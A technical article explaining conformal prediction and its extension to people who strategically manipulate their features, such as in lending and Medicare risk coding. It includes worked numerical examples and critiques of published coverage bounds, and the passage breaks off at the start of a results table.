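# Conformal prediction under strategic feature manipulation and f-divergence distribution shift

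## How conformal prediction works and what it assumes

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that expresses a predictive model's uncertainty by returning a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The user chooses beforehand how often the set should contain the true answer. For example, the set might be "influenza or bronchitis" for a diagnosis, or a range of dollar amounts for a medical bill. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed the method from the late 1990s onwards, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives a textbook account of it.

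Conformal prediction works with any model, whether a linear regression or a neural network, and with data from any distribution. If the model fits badly, the method still works, but the prediction sets are large. The only requirement is that new cases resemble the cases used to set the method up, and this requirement is often not met.

Each case has features X (such as a patient's test results) and a label Y (such as the diagnosis or the bill). Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true label. The target coverage is 1 − α, where α is the miscoverage the user will tolerate.

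### The procedure

The version in common use is split conformal prediction, which divides the labelled data in two. On the first part one trains a model and derives from it a score s(x, y), a number that says how badly label y fits features x. Larger means a worse fit. For a predicted quantity the usual score is the absolute error; for a classifier, one minus the probability that the model gives to y will do. The second part is the calibration set, n labelled cases that played no role in training. Then:

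1. Compute the score of each calibration case with its true label.
2. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold t, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new case with features x, output every label y for which s(x, y) is at most t.

Suppose a clinic has nine calibration patients and wants 80% coverage, so α = 0.2 and k = 0.8 × 10 = 8. The patients' sorted scores are 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.27, 0.35, 0.48, 0.62 and 0.91. The threshold is the eighth smallest, 0.62. For a new patient, the model gives probability 0.55 to influenza, 0.40 to bronchitis and 0.05 to pneumonia. The scores of these labels are 0.45, 0.60 and 0.95, so the prediction set contains influenza and bronchitis but not pneumonia.

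If the clinic had asked for 95% coverage, k would be 10, but there are only nine scores. By convention, the threshold is then infinite and the method returns a set of every possible label. This set always contains the true label but gives the doctor no information.

The split matters because models overfit. Scores tend to be lower on the training cases than on new ones, so a threshold computed from the training scores would be too low.

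### Why the set covers

Let S₁ to S₉ be the clinic's calibration scores, and let S₁₀ be the score of the new patient's true label. S₁₀ is unknown at the time of prediction, but the set contains the true label exactly when S₁₀ is at most the threshold. Assume for now that no two scores are equal. Then S₁₀ is below the eighth smallest of the other nine scores exactly when at most seven of them are smaller than S₁₀, which means that S₁₀ is among the eight smallest of all ten.

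If the ten patients are exchangeable, S₁₀ is equally likely to hold any of the ten ranks, so the probability of coverage is 8/10. For general n, the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is rounded up, and exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise coverage. The formula uses n + 1 because the test score is ranked together with the n calibration scores. With ten calibration cases, using the eighth smallest score would give a coverage probability of 8/11, about 0.73, while using the ninth, as the formula requires, gives about 0.82.

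Exchangeability means that the joint distribution of the calibration and test points does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it, and so do draws without replacement from a fixed list. It does not require independence. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two dependent yes-or-no variables that disagree three quarters of the time and are exchangeable because yes-no and no-yes are equally likely.

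Exchangeability rules out a test point with a different distribution from the calibration points. The proof uses the assumption only to show that all ranks are equally likely. If new patients are harder for the model than the old ones were, S₁₀ will have rank nine or ten more than a fifth of the time. Coverage then drops below 80%, and the procedure does not correct for this. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, describe exchangeability as difficult to verify and often violated.

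### Coverage for whom

Even when the assumption holds, the 80% is marginal coverage, meaning an average over both the new patient and the draw of the calibration set. A clinic, however, keeps using one calibration set. Once the threshold t is fixed, coverage is the share of the population whose true label scores at most t, and that share depends on which nine patients were in the set.

For independent draws without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this share follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, because it behaves like the k-th smallest of n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The clinic's case is Beta(8, 2), with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.12. Roughly one such calibration set in five gives a true coverage below 0.70. With 999 calibration cases the standard deviation shrinks to about 0.013, so a large calibration set is worth having even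 though the marginal guarantee holds for a small one. (This result needs independent draws; exchangeability alone is not enough.)

Coverage can also vary widely between groups of people. If a minority makes up 10% of patients and has coverage of 0.35, while everyone else has 0.85, overall coverage is still the target 0.1 × 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.80. When the groups are known in advance, computing a separate threshold from each group's own calibration cases makes coverage hold within every group, but the calibration sets are smaller.

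This guarantee cannot be extended to each individual without making the prediction sets uninformative. When features vary continuously, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any procedure which guarantees coverage at every feature value, for every distribution, must include each label at each feature value with probability at least 1 − α. A procedure that ignored the data and returned every label with probability 1 − α, and the empty set otherwise, would meet the same guarantee. This is unfortunate because coverage at every feature value would hold however the mix of feature values changed.

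### What a change in distribution can cost

If the minority in the two-group example grows from 10% to 50% of new patients while everything within each group stays the same, coverage falls from 0.80 to 0.60. Bounding such losses without knowing the groups requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

The total variation distance between distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

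TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event (or the supremum of these differences, if no event attains a maximum). It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. In the example it is 0.4, and the event with this difference is "the patient belongs to the minority".

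Now let calibration cases come from P and an independent test case from Q. For a fixed threshold t, "the label is covered" is itself an event, namely that the pair (x, y) satisfies s(x, y) ≤ t. Its probability under Q is therefore at least its probability under P minus TV(P, Q). This is true for every threshold, so it stays true on average over calibration sets, and the average coverage under P is at least 1 − α. Hence

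coverage under Q ≥ 1 − α − TV(P, Q).

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) build their analysis in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* on this inequality. An earlier paper, *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), bounded the loss of coverage for data that need not be independent. The bound depends on how much the distribution of the whole dataset changes when a calibration point and the test point trade places.

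The bound is often pessimistic. In the example, it permits coverage as low as 0.40, while actual coverage is 0.60. Total variation is the largest difference in probability over all events, but coverage depends only on events of the form "the score is at most t". The bound can therefore use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the scores. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (2026) gives bounds of this type and notes that this distance is often much smaller than total variation. In practice, TV(P, Q) is also rarely known. Correia and Louizos call it impractical to estimate without access to the two densities, and a deployed system usually has only samples.

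### A guarantee that failed

The loss of coverage can be large. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five standard classifiers for chronic kidney disease on patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, calibrated each on 60 further patients and aimed for 90% coverage. On 61 held-out patients from the same dataset, four of the five models met the target, with coverage between 91.8% and 98.4%. On 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, coverage for the five models was between 20.6% and 24.7%.

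The failure was easier to notice with some models than with others. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, returned an empty set for more than half of the Boston patients, meaning that neither label scored below the threshold. It had done so for only about 3% of the Indian test patients, so a doctor would have had a warning. Logistic regression gave no warning. It assigned every Boston patient exactly one label, which looks like confidence, but the label was right for only 23.7% of them. That is also the share of Boston patients who had the disease (23 of 97, against 62.5% in Vellore), so a rule that called everybody ill would have scored the same. The random forest's coverage fell from 0.967 to 0.206. By the bound from the previous section, this is possible only if the two distributions are at least about 0.76 apart in total variation, ignoring sampling error.

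It is an extreme case, and Eniolade presents it as a stress test, not as external validation. The Boston records lacked seven of the 24 features, which Eniolade filled in with typical values from the Indian data. Some of the collapse therefore probably comes from missing measurements rather than differences between the patients. The sample of 97 patients is also small, but chance could not explain a gap between 0.25 and 0.90.

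In the study, logistic regression's coverage was only 0.803 on the Indian test patients, where the guarantee should have applied. Eniolade attributes this to the model's poorly calibrated probabilities, but the rank argument works for any score, however poor. Chance may well explain the shortfall. With 60 calibration and 61 test patients, measured coverage has a standard deviation of about five percentage points, and the shortfall is a little under two standard deviations.

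### Two kinds of change

In the kidney study, a classifier trained in Vellore was applied to patients in Boston, whose blood values it had not affected. In other cases, the data change because of the model.

Medicare Advantage, the US programme in which the government pays private insurers to cover older people, is an example of strategic feature manipulation. Payments depend on a risk score, which a published formula computes from each patient's recorded diagnoses. Insurers respond by reporting more diagnoses, or more severe ones. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) models this response as a trade-off. An organisation changes the reported features from x to x + a, which gains it θᵀa under a linear formula with coefficients θ and incurs a cost of ½aᵀHa, where the matrix H determines how costly each change is. Maximising the gain minus the cost gives a = H⁻¹θ,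 so doubling the coefficients doubles the inflation.

Coverage fails because the patient's true cost of care doesn't change when the reporting does. If heavier reporting raises every predicted cost by $1,000, intervals calibrated on honest reports also move up by $1,000, and more of the true costs fall below them.

The real effect is sizeable, although not all of it is gaming. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimates in its yearly status report, *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), that Medicare Advantage risk scores in 2026 are about 10% above those of similar patients in traditional Medicare. After a standard downward adjustment, about 4% remains, worth $22 billion. The causes include fraud but also more complete record-keeping, and MedPAC says it often cannot separate them. The estimates are disputed. Becker's, in *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than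 fee for service*, reported criticism of the commission's methods and a rival set of coding estimates from Medicare officials. More relevant here, the gap in risk scores was about 14% in 2024, and MedPAC attributes the decline to a new risk formula.

A setting is called performative when deploying a predictor changes the distribution of the data. Strategic reporting is one example, and lending is another, because a lending rule decides who gets credit and so affects who later defaults. The test distribution then depends on the deployed model, and data collected before deployment cannot reflect the change. In *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2024) treat the case where people alter their features but the label stays fixed. They calibrate against the worst score over a set of plausible alterations. The distribution can also shift for reasons unrelated to the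 model, such as a move to a new population. A common remedy in that case, as Correia and Louizos note, is to reweight the calibration cases to better match the new population, which requires some prior information about the shift. An alternative is to protect against every test distribution within a given distance of the original, measured by an f-divergence such as total variation.

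## Calibrating against a set of possible manipulations

Suppose a lender predicts whether applicants will repay a loan or default. Applicants can change the features the model uses, for instance by opening or closing accounts, without becoming more likely to repay. Strategic Conformal Prediction (Csillag et al., AISTATS 2025) raises the threshold, without changing the model or the score, so that the prediction set still contains the true label as often as promised after applicants make such changes.

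An alteration Δ is a rule, possibly random, that turns a person's original features x into the features Δ(x) that the model receives. The analyst decides which alterations are plausible and collects them in a set D. "Change nothing" should be one of them, since otherwise honest applicants have no guarantee. The label Y stays the same throughout. The aim is

P(for every Δ in D, the prediction set for Δ(X) contains Y) ≥ 1 − α.

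Because "for every Δ in D" is inside the probability, the guarantee above holds even if different people choose different alterations from D, and even if they choose with full knowledge of their own label. A separate guarantee for each alteration would be weaker. Suppose two alterations each remove the true label from the prediction set for 10% of applicants, and the two groups don't overlap. Coverage is 90% if everyone uses the same alteration, but 80% if each applicant uses whichever one works for them.

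### Raising the threshold

Only the calibration step differs from ordinary split conformal prediction:

1. For each calibration case, compute the score s(Δ(xᵢ), yᵢ) under every Δ in D and keep the largest value, Sᵢ.
2. Take the k-th smallest of these maxima as the threshold t, with the same k as before.
3. For a new person who presents features x′, output every label y for which s(x′, y) is at most t.

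In the third step, the lender does not have to guess whether x′ has been manipulated. But the calibration features must be the original ones, from before people had a reason to alter them.

With nine past applicants and a coverage target of 80%, k = 8. The score is one minus the model's probability for the label. D contains "change nothing" and one manipulation that lowers the model's probability of default.

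| Applicant | True label | Original score | Score after the trick | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repaid | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 2 | repaid | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 3 | repaid | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 4 | repaid | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 5 | repaid | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 6 | repaid | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 7 | defaulted | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | defaulted | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
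| 9 | defaulted | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The trick makes repayment look more likely, so it lowers the score of the true label for applicants who repaid and raises it for those who defaulted. Ordinary calibration sets the threshold at the eighth smallest original score, 0.45, and all three defaulters could then use the trick to remove "default" from their prediction sets. If we instead calibrate on the larger of each applicant's scores with and without the trick, the eighth smallest is 0.65, and only applicant 9 could do so.

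Consider a new applicant to whom the model gives a 0.60 probability of default, or 0.40 after the trick. With the threshold at 0.45, the trick changes the prediction set from "default" to "repay". With the threshold at 0.65, the set contains both labels with or without the trick. The lender learns less about this applicant but no longer gets a wrong answer. Applicants whose submitted features give a default probability below 0.35 still get "repay" alone.

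### Why the guarantee holds

Let φ(x, y) be the largest score that label y can have when a person with original features x uses an alteration from D. The new person's set contains the true label under every alteration exactly when φ(X, Y) is at most t. The calibration maxima are values of the same function, Sᵢ = φ(Xᵢ, Yᵢ). If the n + 1 people are exchangeable before anyone alters anything, their maxima are also exchangeable, because the same function is applied to each person. The rank argument of the previous section then applies to the maxima instead of the scores, so φ(X, Y) is at most t with probability at least 1 − α. Ordinary conformal prediction is the case where D contains only the alteration that changes nothing.

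The proof requires φ to be the same function for everyone and to be chosen without looking at the calibration data. An analyst who wants to learn plausible alterations from data should therefore use the training data. Within D, people may exploit any weakness of the model or the score.

If the alterations are random, the analyst has to draw the randomness independently and in the same way for each calibration case. The guarantee then covers one draw per person. Someone who can resit a test until the result is good gets more than one draw, so D has to include repeated attempts for the guarantee to cover them.

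As in the ordinary case, the guarantee is an average over calibration sets. Csillag and colleagues also give a version for the calibration set that one actually has. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set,

coverage under every Δ in D, given the calibration set ≥ 1 − α − √(log(1/δ)/2n).

With 999 calibration cases, a 90% target and δ = 0.05, the loss is 0.039, so coverage is at least 0.861 for at least 95% of calibration sets. Halving the loss takes four times as many cases. The proof uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution of a sample can differ from the true one at any point. The theorem is stated for every δ between 0 and 1, but the proof only covers δ up to 1/2. This gap matters little in practice, because with a larger δ the guarantee could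 fail for more than half of calibration sets.

The bound is also somewhat loose because the inequality controls the error at all thresholds at once, while the method uses only one. The Beta distribution from the previous section gives a tighter bound, about 0.884 instead of 0.861. It applies to the maxima as it does to ordinary scores, provided there are no ties.

### How much wider the sets become

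Adding an alteration to D can raise the maxima but never lower them, so an analyst who guards against more alterations gets larger sets. If D contains alterations that can push every score to its highest value, the sets become vacuous. Mahrous and Di Pietro object that sets built for the worst plausible response may be unnecessarily wide when people respond less. They think the approach suits cases where the response is unknown and robustness is the priority.

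If the score is the absolute error of a predicted quantity, and no alteration in D moves the prediction by more than b, then no score rises by more than b, so the threshold rises by at most b and the interval widens by at most 2b. In the Medicare example, where heavier reporting raises predicted costs by up to $1,000, the intervals would widen by at most $2,000. Half of that widening is unnecessary, because inflated predictions only risk putting the lower end of the interval above the true cost. An analyst could widen only the lower end by calibrating the two ends separately with signed errors.

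Csillag and colleagues instead bound the expected widening by twice the total variation distance between the distributions of the ordinary and strategic thresholds, with length measured as a share of the whole label range. This bound implies that sets do not grow if alterations leave the scores unchanged, but it is less useful otherwise. With a large calibration set, each threshold hardly varies, so even slightly different thresholds have distributions that barely overlap. The bound then approaches 2, which is twice the length of the longest possible interval.

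### Three ways to choose the alterations

The guarantee is only as good as D, and the method itself does not supply D. Csillag and colleagues suggest three constructions, which differ in what the analyst has to know about people. (If D simply contains every change up to a certain size, the problem becomes one of defending against adversarial attacks, to which a later section returns.)

**Utility minus cost.** This construction uses the same trade-off between gain and cost as the Medicare model in the previous section. The analyst specifies a utility u(x′), the value of presenting features x′, and a cost c(x, x′) of getting there from x. A fully rational person picks the x′ that maximises u(x′) − c(x, x′). Many people will do less than this, so Csillag and colleagues divide the cost by a number λ between 0 and 1:

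Δ(x) = the x′ that maximises u(x′) − c(x, x′)/λ.

At λ = 1 this is the fully rational response. As λ approaches 0 the cost grows without limit and the person changes nothing. D contains the responses for a range of values of λ.

In the Medicare model, Mahrous and Di Pietro use a linear utility θᵀx′ and a cost of c times the squared distance, so the best response is x + θ/(2c). Rescaling the cost changes this to x + λθ/(2c), so a person with λ = 0.5 moves half as far in the same direction. If the prediction model is also linear and the score is the absolute error, the largest score occurs at either λ = 0 (no change) or λ = 1 (the full response), so D needs only those two. Mahrous and Di Pietro's experiments use decision trees, whose predictions can jump up and down between these two points, so intermediate values of λ matter too.

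In conformal prediction, it is natural to assume that people manipulate their features to keep certain labels out of the prediction set. If Ω is the group of unwanted labels, the natural utility is the lowest score among them, u(x′) = min over y in Ω of s(x′, y), because every unwanted label is excluded once this score exceeds the threshold. A student who wants to exclude "will drop out" maximises this utility by minimising the model's predicted probability of dropping out.

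When the model predicts a quantity, the natural utility can stay at zero even as the prediction improves. Suppose a winery wants to rule out all quality ratings from 0 to 7, and the score is the absolute error. If the predicted rating is in that range, it exactly matches an unwanted rating, so the utility is zero. Improving the prediction from 5 to 6 doesn't change the utility, so a search that relies on small gains has nothing to follow. The utility listed for the wine data is instead the largest distance between the prediction and any rating from 0 to 7. It rewards going from 5 to 6, but for a wine predicted below 3.5 it rewards a lower prediction, which no winery would want.

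The cost is harder to specify than the utility, and errors in it can matter a great deal. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, study linear classifiers trained to withstand manipulation under an assumed cost. For any two costs that weight the features differently, they construct a population on which every classifier that is perfect under one cost is wrong half the time under the other. This worst-case result concerns training rather than calibration, but their remedy of preparing for a whole set of plausible costs carries over easily, since the analyst can include in D the best response to each plausible cost.

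Costs also differ between people. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023) gives the example of students from poorer families, for whom retaking the SAT or enrolling in extra classes is harder. The analyst does not need to know each person's cost, because each person may use a different alteration in D. The range of λ only has to be wide enough to cover the best-resourced applicants, including values above 1 for people whose costs are lower than assumed. Csillag and colleagues used λ = 0.0000001, 1 and 5 in their experiments, which correspond to practically no effort, full rationality, and full rationality at a fifth of the cost. The drawback is that one threshold then applies to everybody, including those for whom the manipulation was never feasible.

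The analyst may instead have a simulator, a program M that imitates one step of behaviour, such as what an applicant might do in a month to look better. Applying it once gives M(x), applying it twice gives M(M(x)), and so on up to a chosen number of steps. D contains x and all these results, so the number of steps represents effort. The analyst doesn't have to specify a utility or cost, but does have to trust the simulator and know roughly how long people will keep going.

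Csillag and colleagues suggest that a large language model could serve as the simulator. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) provides some evidence on this. The study simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 advise them on where to put their effort, and compared the results with the utility-minus-cost model. The language models were not given the decision rule. In hiring, GPT-5's advice raised the applicants' average rating by 0.312, against 0.273 in the economic model. In loan applications, the economic model predicted a rise of 0.095, while the three language models' advice produced rises of between 0.002 and 0.010. A lender who had built D from that advice would have prepared for almost no manipulation. The study involved no human subjects, so it doesn't show whether the language models or the economic model came closer to what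 applicants do.

The loan setting also raises doubt about the assumption that labels stay fixed. GPT-5 told applicants to reduce their debt ratio and increase their income, which Xie and colleagues treat as changes that make repayment more likely. In the economic model, most of the effort went into changing the number of property loans, which they treat as cosmetic. Strategic Conformal Prediction is designed for the second kind of change. If a borrower pays off debts and then repays a loan that would otherwise have gone bad, the true label no longer matches the one in the calibration data, and the guarantee does not apply. Csillag and colleagues call the assumption restrictive but typical of the field, and leave changing labels to future work.

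**Iterative random search.** The analyst specifies a utility but replaces the optimisation with trial and error. At each step, the program tries a few small random changes to the current features and moves to the one with the highest utility. As before, D contains the results after each number of steps. Including the current features among the candidates ensures that no step lowers the utility. The experiments used only two random changes per step, with a spread based on the covariance of the data.

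Simulating manipulation with random changes is much easier than computing an exact best response, which requires solving a difficult optimisation problem for every calibration case. It also works with models that have no gradients, and it may be closer to how people behave. Effort is limited only by the number of steps, so the analyst still has to decide how many steps, how many tries and how large a change are realistic. The changes also need to be limited to ones people can actually make, which rules out lowering an applicant's age, for example.

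All three constructions may leave out something that people really do. The next section deals with what this does to coverage.

### When people respond to the threshold

So far the alterations could depend on the score but not on the threshold. The proof fails without this restriction, because the threshold comes from the calibration cases. If the new person responds to the threshold, their score depends on everybody else's, and the ranks may no longer be equally likely.

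Yet people would naturally respond to the threshold. An applicant gains nothing by raising the score of "default" from 0.3 to 0.5 if the threshold is 0.65. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) describes the standard assumption in models of strategic behaviour that people keep their current features if no change within reach would get them accepted. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld likewise assume that a person moves only if the move turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than the acceptance is worth.

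In the table of nine applicants, suppose that the score after the trick is now the highest each applicant can reach, and that applicants raise their scores no further than they have to. The lender first calibrates in the ordinary way, gets a threshold of 0.45, and predicts how applicants will respond to it. Applicants 7 and 8 will raise the score of "default" to 0.46, while applicant 9 is already above the threshold at 0.60. The eighth smallest of the new scores is 0.46, so the lender adopts that as the threshold. Applicants 7 and 8 then go to 0.47, and the same three defaulters escape as before the recalibration.

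Csillag and colleagues propose including the response to every possible threshold in D. D then contains the response to whatever threshold the calibration produces, and no longer depends on that threshold. In the example, applicants 7, 8 and 9 can raise the score of "default" to as much as 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80, depending on the threshold. The last column of the table lists these scores, and calibrating with them again gives a threshold of 0.65.

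In this example the remedy loses no precision. Defaulters who can get past 0.65 do so and the others don't try, so those whom the calibration counts as lost are exactly those who escape. The remedy becomes wasteful when people would react strongly to thresholds that the lender never uses. Suppose an applicant raises the score of "default" from 0.40 to 0.90 if the threshold is below 0.60. From 0.60 upwards, so many sets contain both labels that the lender stops acting on them, and the applicant leaves the score at 0.40. The calibration records 0.90 for this person, although any threshold from 0.60 upwards would keep "default" in the set. With enough such applicants, the threshold ends up unnecessarily high, near 0.90.

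A general result from conformal risk control suggests a less demanding option. Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction from missed labels to other losses that depend on the threshold. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that its guarantee can fail by an arbitrary amount if the loss does not steadily fall as the threshold rises, as can happen when people respond to the threshold. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that replacing the loss at t with its largest value at t or any higher threshold restores the guarantee.

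For strategic responses, this means recording the highest threshold at which the person in each calibration case would still escape. For the applicant above, that is 0.60 rather than 0.90. The resulting threshold is never higher than the one from including every response, because a person can escape at threshold t only with a score above t. The two methods give the same result for the nine applicants in the table.

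Both methods require the analyst to predict how each person would respond to thresholds that nobody has used, and to compute the worst case over all of them. In practice, the analyst runs a separate search for each threshold on a grid. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids these predictions by starting from a safe threshold and lowering it over repeated deployments, so it belongs with the methods for recalibrating after deployment.

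Keeping the threshold secret would not fully solve the problem, because people will still respond to what they believe it is, and each published decision improves their estimate. The independence assumption is most plausible for a new system and becomes less plausible as applicants share what they learn.

### Separate guarantees for groups and labels

Csillag and colleagues also adapt the usual remedy for uneven coverage between groups, which is to set a separate threshold for each group. They compute each threshold from the maxima of that group's calibration cases and assign a new person to a group by their features. If a person belongs to several groups, the highest of those groups' thresholds applies. Csillag and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − α within every group, for all alterations in D at once.

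As stated, the theorem is not true in general. The guarantee concerns a person's original group, but the method determines the group from the features the person presents, which may be altered. The first step of the proof implicitly uses the original group's threshold.

In one counterexample, the largest scores of self-employed applicants are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those of salaried applicants between 0 and 0.5. With plenty of data and an 80% coverage target, the thresholds are 0.8 for the self-employed and 0.4 for the salaried. If the alterations that raise self-employed applicants' scores the most also make them look salaried, the method applies the 0.4 threshold to them, and their coverage falls to 40%.

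The proof does hold if no alteration in D moves anyone out of their group. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (2021), a paper on fair classification with strategic applicants, explicitly assumes that people cannot lie about group membership. The theorem needs a similar but slightly weaker condition, which lets people change groups as long as the highest threshold that applies to them does not fall. For example, a salaried applicant who passes as self-employed merely gets a larger prediction set.

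The lender can meet the condition by defining groups by features that applicants cannot change, or by taking the group from a source that applicants do not control, such as a tax record. Otherwise, the lender can work out which groups a person with the presented features might have come from, and use the highest of those groups' thresholds. This restores the guarantee, but if everyone can pass for a member of any group, the lender must apply the highest group threshold to everyone.

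Calibrating separately for each label avoids this problem because alterations do not change the label. This version includes a label y if its score is at most the threshold computed from the calibration cases whose true label is y. It deserves more attention in strategic settings than the single supplementary section that Csillag and colleagues give it. In the lending example, only defaulters gain by removing their true label. If 10% of applicants default and the target is 90%, the lender can meet the overall guarantee with sets that omit "default" for every defaulter, which a separate threshold for "default" prevents.

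The lender needs at least four defaulters to compute a finite threshold for "default" with an 80% coverage target, but the table has only three. The threshold would therefore be infinite, and every applicant's prediction set would include "default".

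## When people manipulate differently than assumed

Strategic Conformal Prediction guarantees coverage only for the alterations in D, and D is the analyst's guess. Real applicants will do something at least slightly different. Csillag and colleagues bound how far coverage can fall as a result and test the method in simulations on nine datasets.

### A bound on the lost coverage

Let Δ* be what people really do. For a person with original features x, both Δ*(x) and an assumed alteration Δ(x) may be random, so each has a probability distribution over the features that the model will receive. The bound takes the total variation distance between these two distributions for each x, averages it over the population, and uses the member of D with the smallest average:

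coverage under Δ* ≥ 1 − α − min over Δ in D of E[TV(Δ(X), Δ*(X) given X)].

The proof uses the same argument as the total variation bound in the first section. People's behaviour does not change the joint distribution of the original features and the label, so only the difference in behaviour matters. Unlike the members of D, Δ* may depend on the threshold. The proof assumes that people with the same features behave the same way regardless of their label. If defaulters behave differently from other applicants with the same features, the distance must be computed for each combination of features and label.

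Suppose the lender assumes that every applicant overstates their income by exactly $1,000, but they all overstate it by $1,050. For each applicant, the assumed and the real alteration lead to two different incomes with certainty. The total variation distance between two such distributions is 1, however close the two incomes are. The bound then permits coverage of zero, although the extra $50 would hardly change most scores. (If only 5% of applicants deviate from the assumed behaviour, the average distance is 0.05 and the bound is still useful.)

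Csillag and colleagues therefore advise analysts to make the alterations in D somewhat random. If the overstatement is normally distributed across similar applicants, with a standard deviation of $500, then assuming a mean of $1,000 when the true mean is $1,050 gives a distance of only 0.04, and coverage with a 90% target is at least 86%. But this works only if real behaviour varies in a similar way. If everyone adds exactly $1,050, the distance is still 1, no matter how much noise the analyst puts into D. Small errors also add up across features. With 100 features that vary independently, an error of a tenth of a standard deviation in each gives a distance of 0.38.

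The problem with deterministic alterations is avoidable. The bound compares behaviour person by person, but coverage depends only on the presented features and the label, so we can instead compare the population the lender expects with the actual one. Mahrous and Di Pietro measure distance this way, between whole distributions of features and labels. Suppose income is the only feature, and presented incomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $20,000 among both repayers and defaulters. If everyone's presented income is $50 higher than the lender expects, the population changes by a total variation distance of about 0.001, so the coverage loss is at most 0.001 even though the alteration is deterministic.

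The published bound is also too pessimistic when people manipulate differently. Suppose half the applicants manipulate by one step and half by three, and D contains both behaviors. No single member of D matches more than half the applicants, so the bound can fall to 40% when the target is 90%. The original guarantee still applies in full, because it allows each person to use a different member of D. Choosing the closest member of D separately for each person before averaging corrects the bound.

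None of these versions gives the lender a usable number, because computing the distance requires knowing Δ*. They also don't protect against a trick the analyst didn't anticipate. In the nine-applicant example, calibrating against one trick raised the threshold to 0.65, and only one defaulter could still escape. If applicants find a second trick that raises all three defaulters' scores above 0.65, all three escape again.

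Deliberate attacks on deep learning models raise the same difficulty. *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* warns that unknown attacks can destroy coverage or make the uncertainty too large.

### When effort levels off

If D contains the results of successive steps of manipulation, the analyst has to stop at some number of steps, and people may continue past it. Suppose the altered features converge in total variation to a final distribution as the number of steps grows. Csillag and colleagues show that coverage for people who have reached that final state is then at least 1 − α − ε, where ε shrinks to zero as the analyst includes more steps.

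Suppose that each month, 30% of the applicants who are still adjusting their features finish. After ten months, about 2.8% (0.7¹⁰) are still adjusting. A lender who includes ten months of manipulation in D and aims for 90% coverage therefore gets at least 87.2% once everyone has finished.

Actual coverage may reach 90%. The calibration uses each person's worst result over all ten months, but a person who has finished presents only one set of features, and this difference can make up for the missing 2.8%.

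Coverage requires only the scores to settle, not the features. A model built from decision trees gives the same prediction over whole regions, so people can keep changing their features without changing any score. But if people keep finding new ways to raise their scores, no number of steps is enough.

### Interval length for a model that is hard to manipulate

Protecting against manipulation widens the intervals by an amount that depends on the model as well as on D. When the score is the absolute error, alterations that move the prediction by at most b widen the interval by at most 2b, as the previous section showed. If the model's error on honest features never exceeds M, the interval is therefore at most 2(M + b) long, provided there are enough calibration cases for a finite threshold. For example, if a model predicts medical costs to within $500 on honest features and manipulation can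 shift its predictions by up to $100, the intervals are at most $1,200 long.

Csillag and colleagues prove a result of the same kind, in which the length is at most 2M plus twice the total variation distance between the distributions of the ordinary and the strategic thresholds. As the previous section explained, that distance can be close to 1 even when the thresholds are almost equal, so the simpler bound is usually more informative. (Because they measure length as a share of the label range, M should be divided by the range too, and the factor of two before the distance is unnecessary.)

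Both versions imply that short intervals suffice when the model is accurate and resists manipulation. This is a reason to improve the model before calibrating it, and the experiments test one way to do so.

### Tests on nine datasets

Csillag and colleagues used public datasets and assigned a motive to the people in each. Students want to rule out "will drop out", spammers want to rule out "spam", and sellers in an online shop want to rule out "no sale". The other datasets concern credit default in Taiwan, a bank's marketing campaign, income, shares of news articles, wine quality and the productivity of garment workers.

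For each dataset, they trained two XGBoost models. The plain model used the original training data. For the second, they simulated how people would alter their features in response to the current model, trained a new model on the altered features with the original labels, and repeated this ten times. They then applied both ordinary and strategic calibration to each model, with α = 0.1.

The simulated people altered their features based on either utility minus cost or an iterative random search. The cost was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change relative to how much the features normally vary together. The table shows results for the first method. Coverage is the share of test cases whose true label stays in the set under every alteration in D. The last two columns show how much larger the strategic sets were than the ordinary ones, measured in labels for the first six tasks and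 in the units of the predicted quantity for the last three.

| Task | Ordinary coverage, plain model | Ordinary coverage, retrained | Strategic coverage, plain model | Strategic coverage, retrained | Added size, plain model | Added size, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student dropout | 57% | 76% | 90% | 91% | 1.08 | 0.52 |
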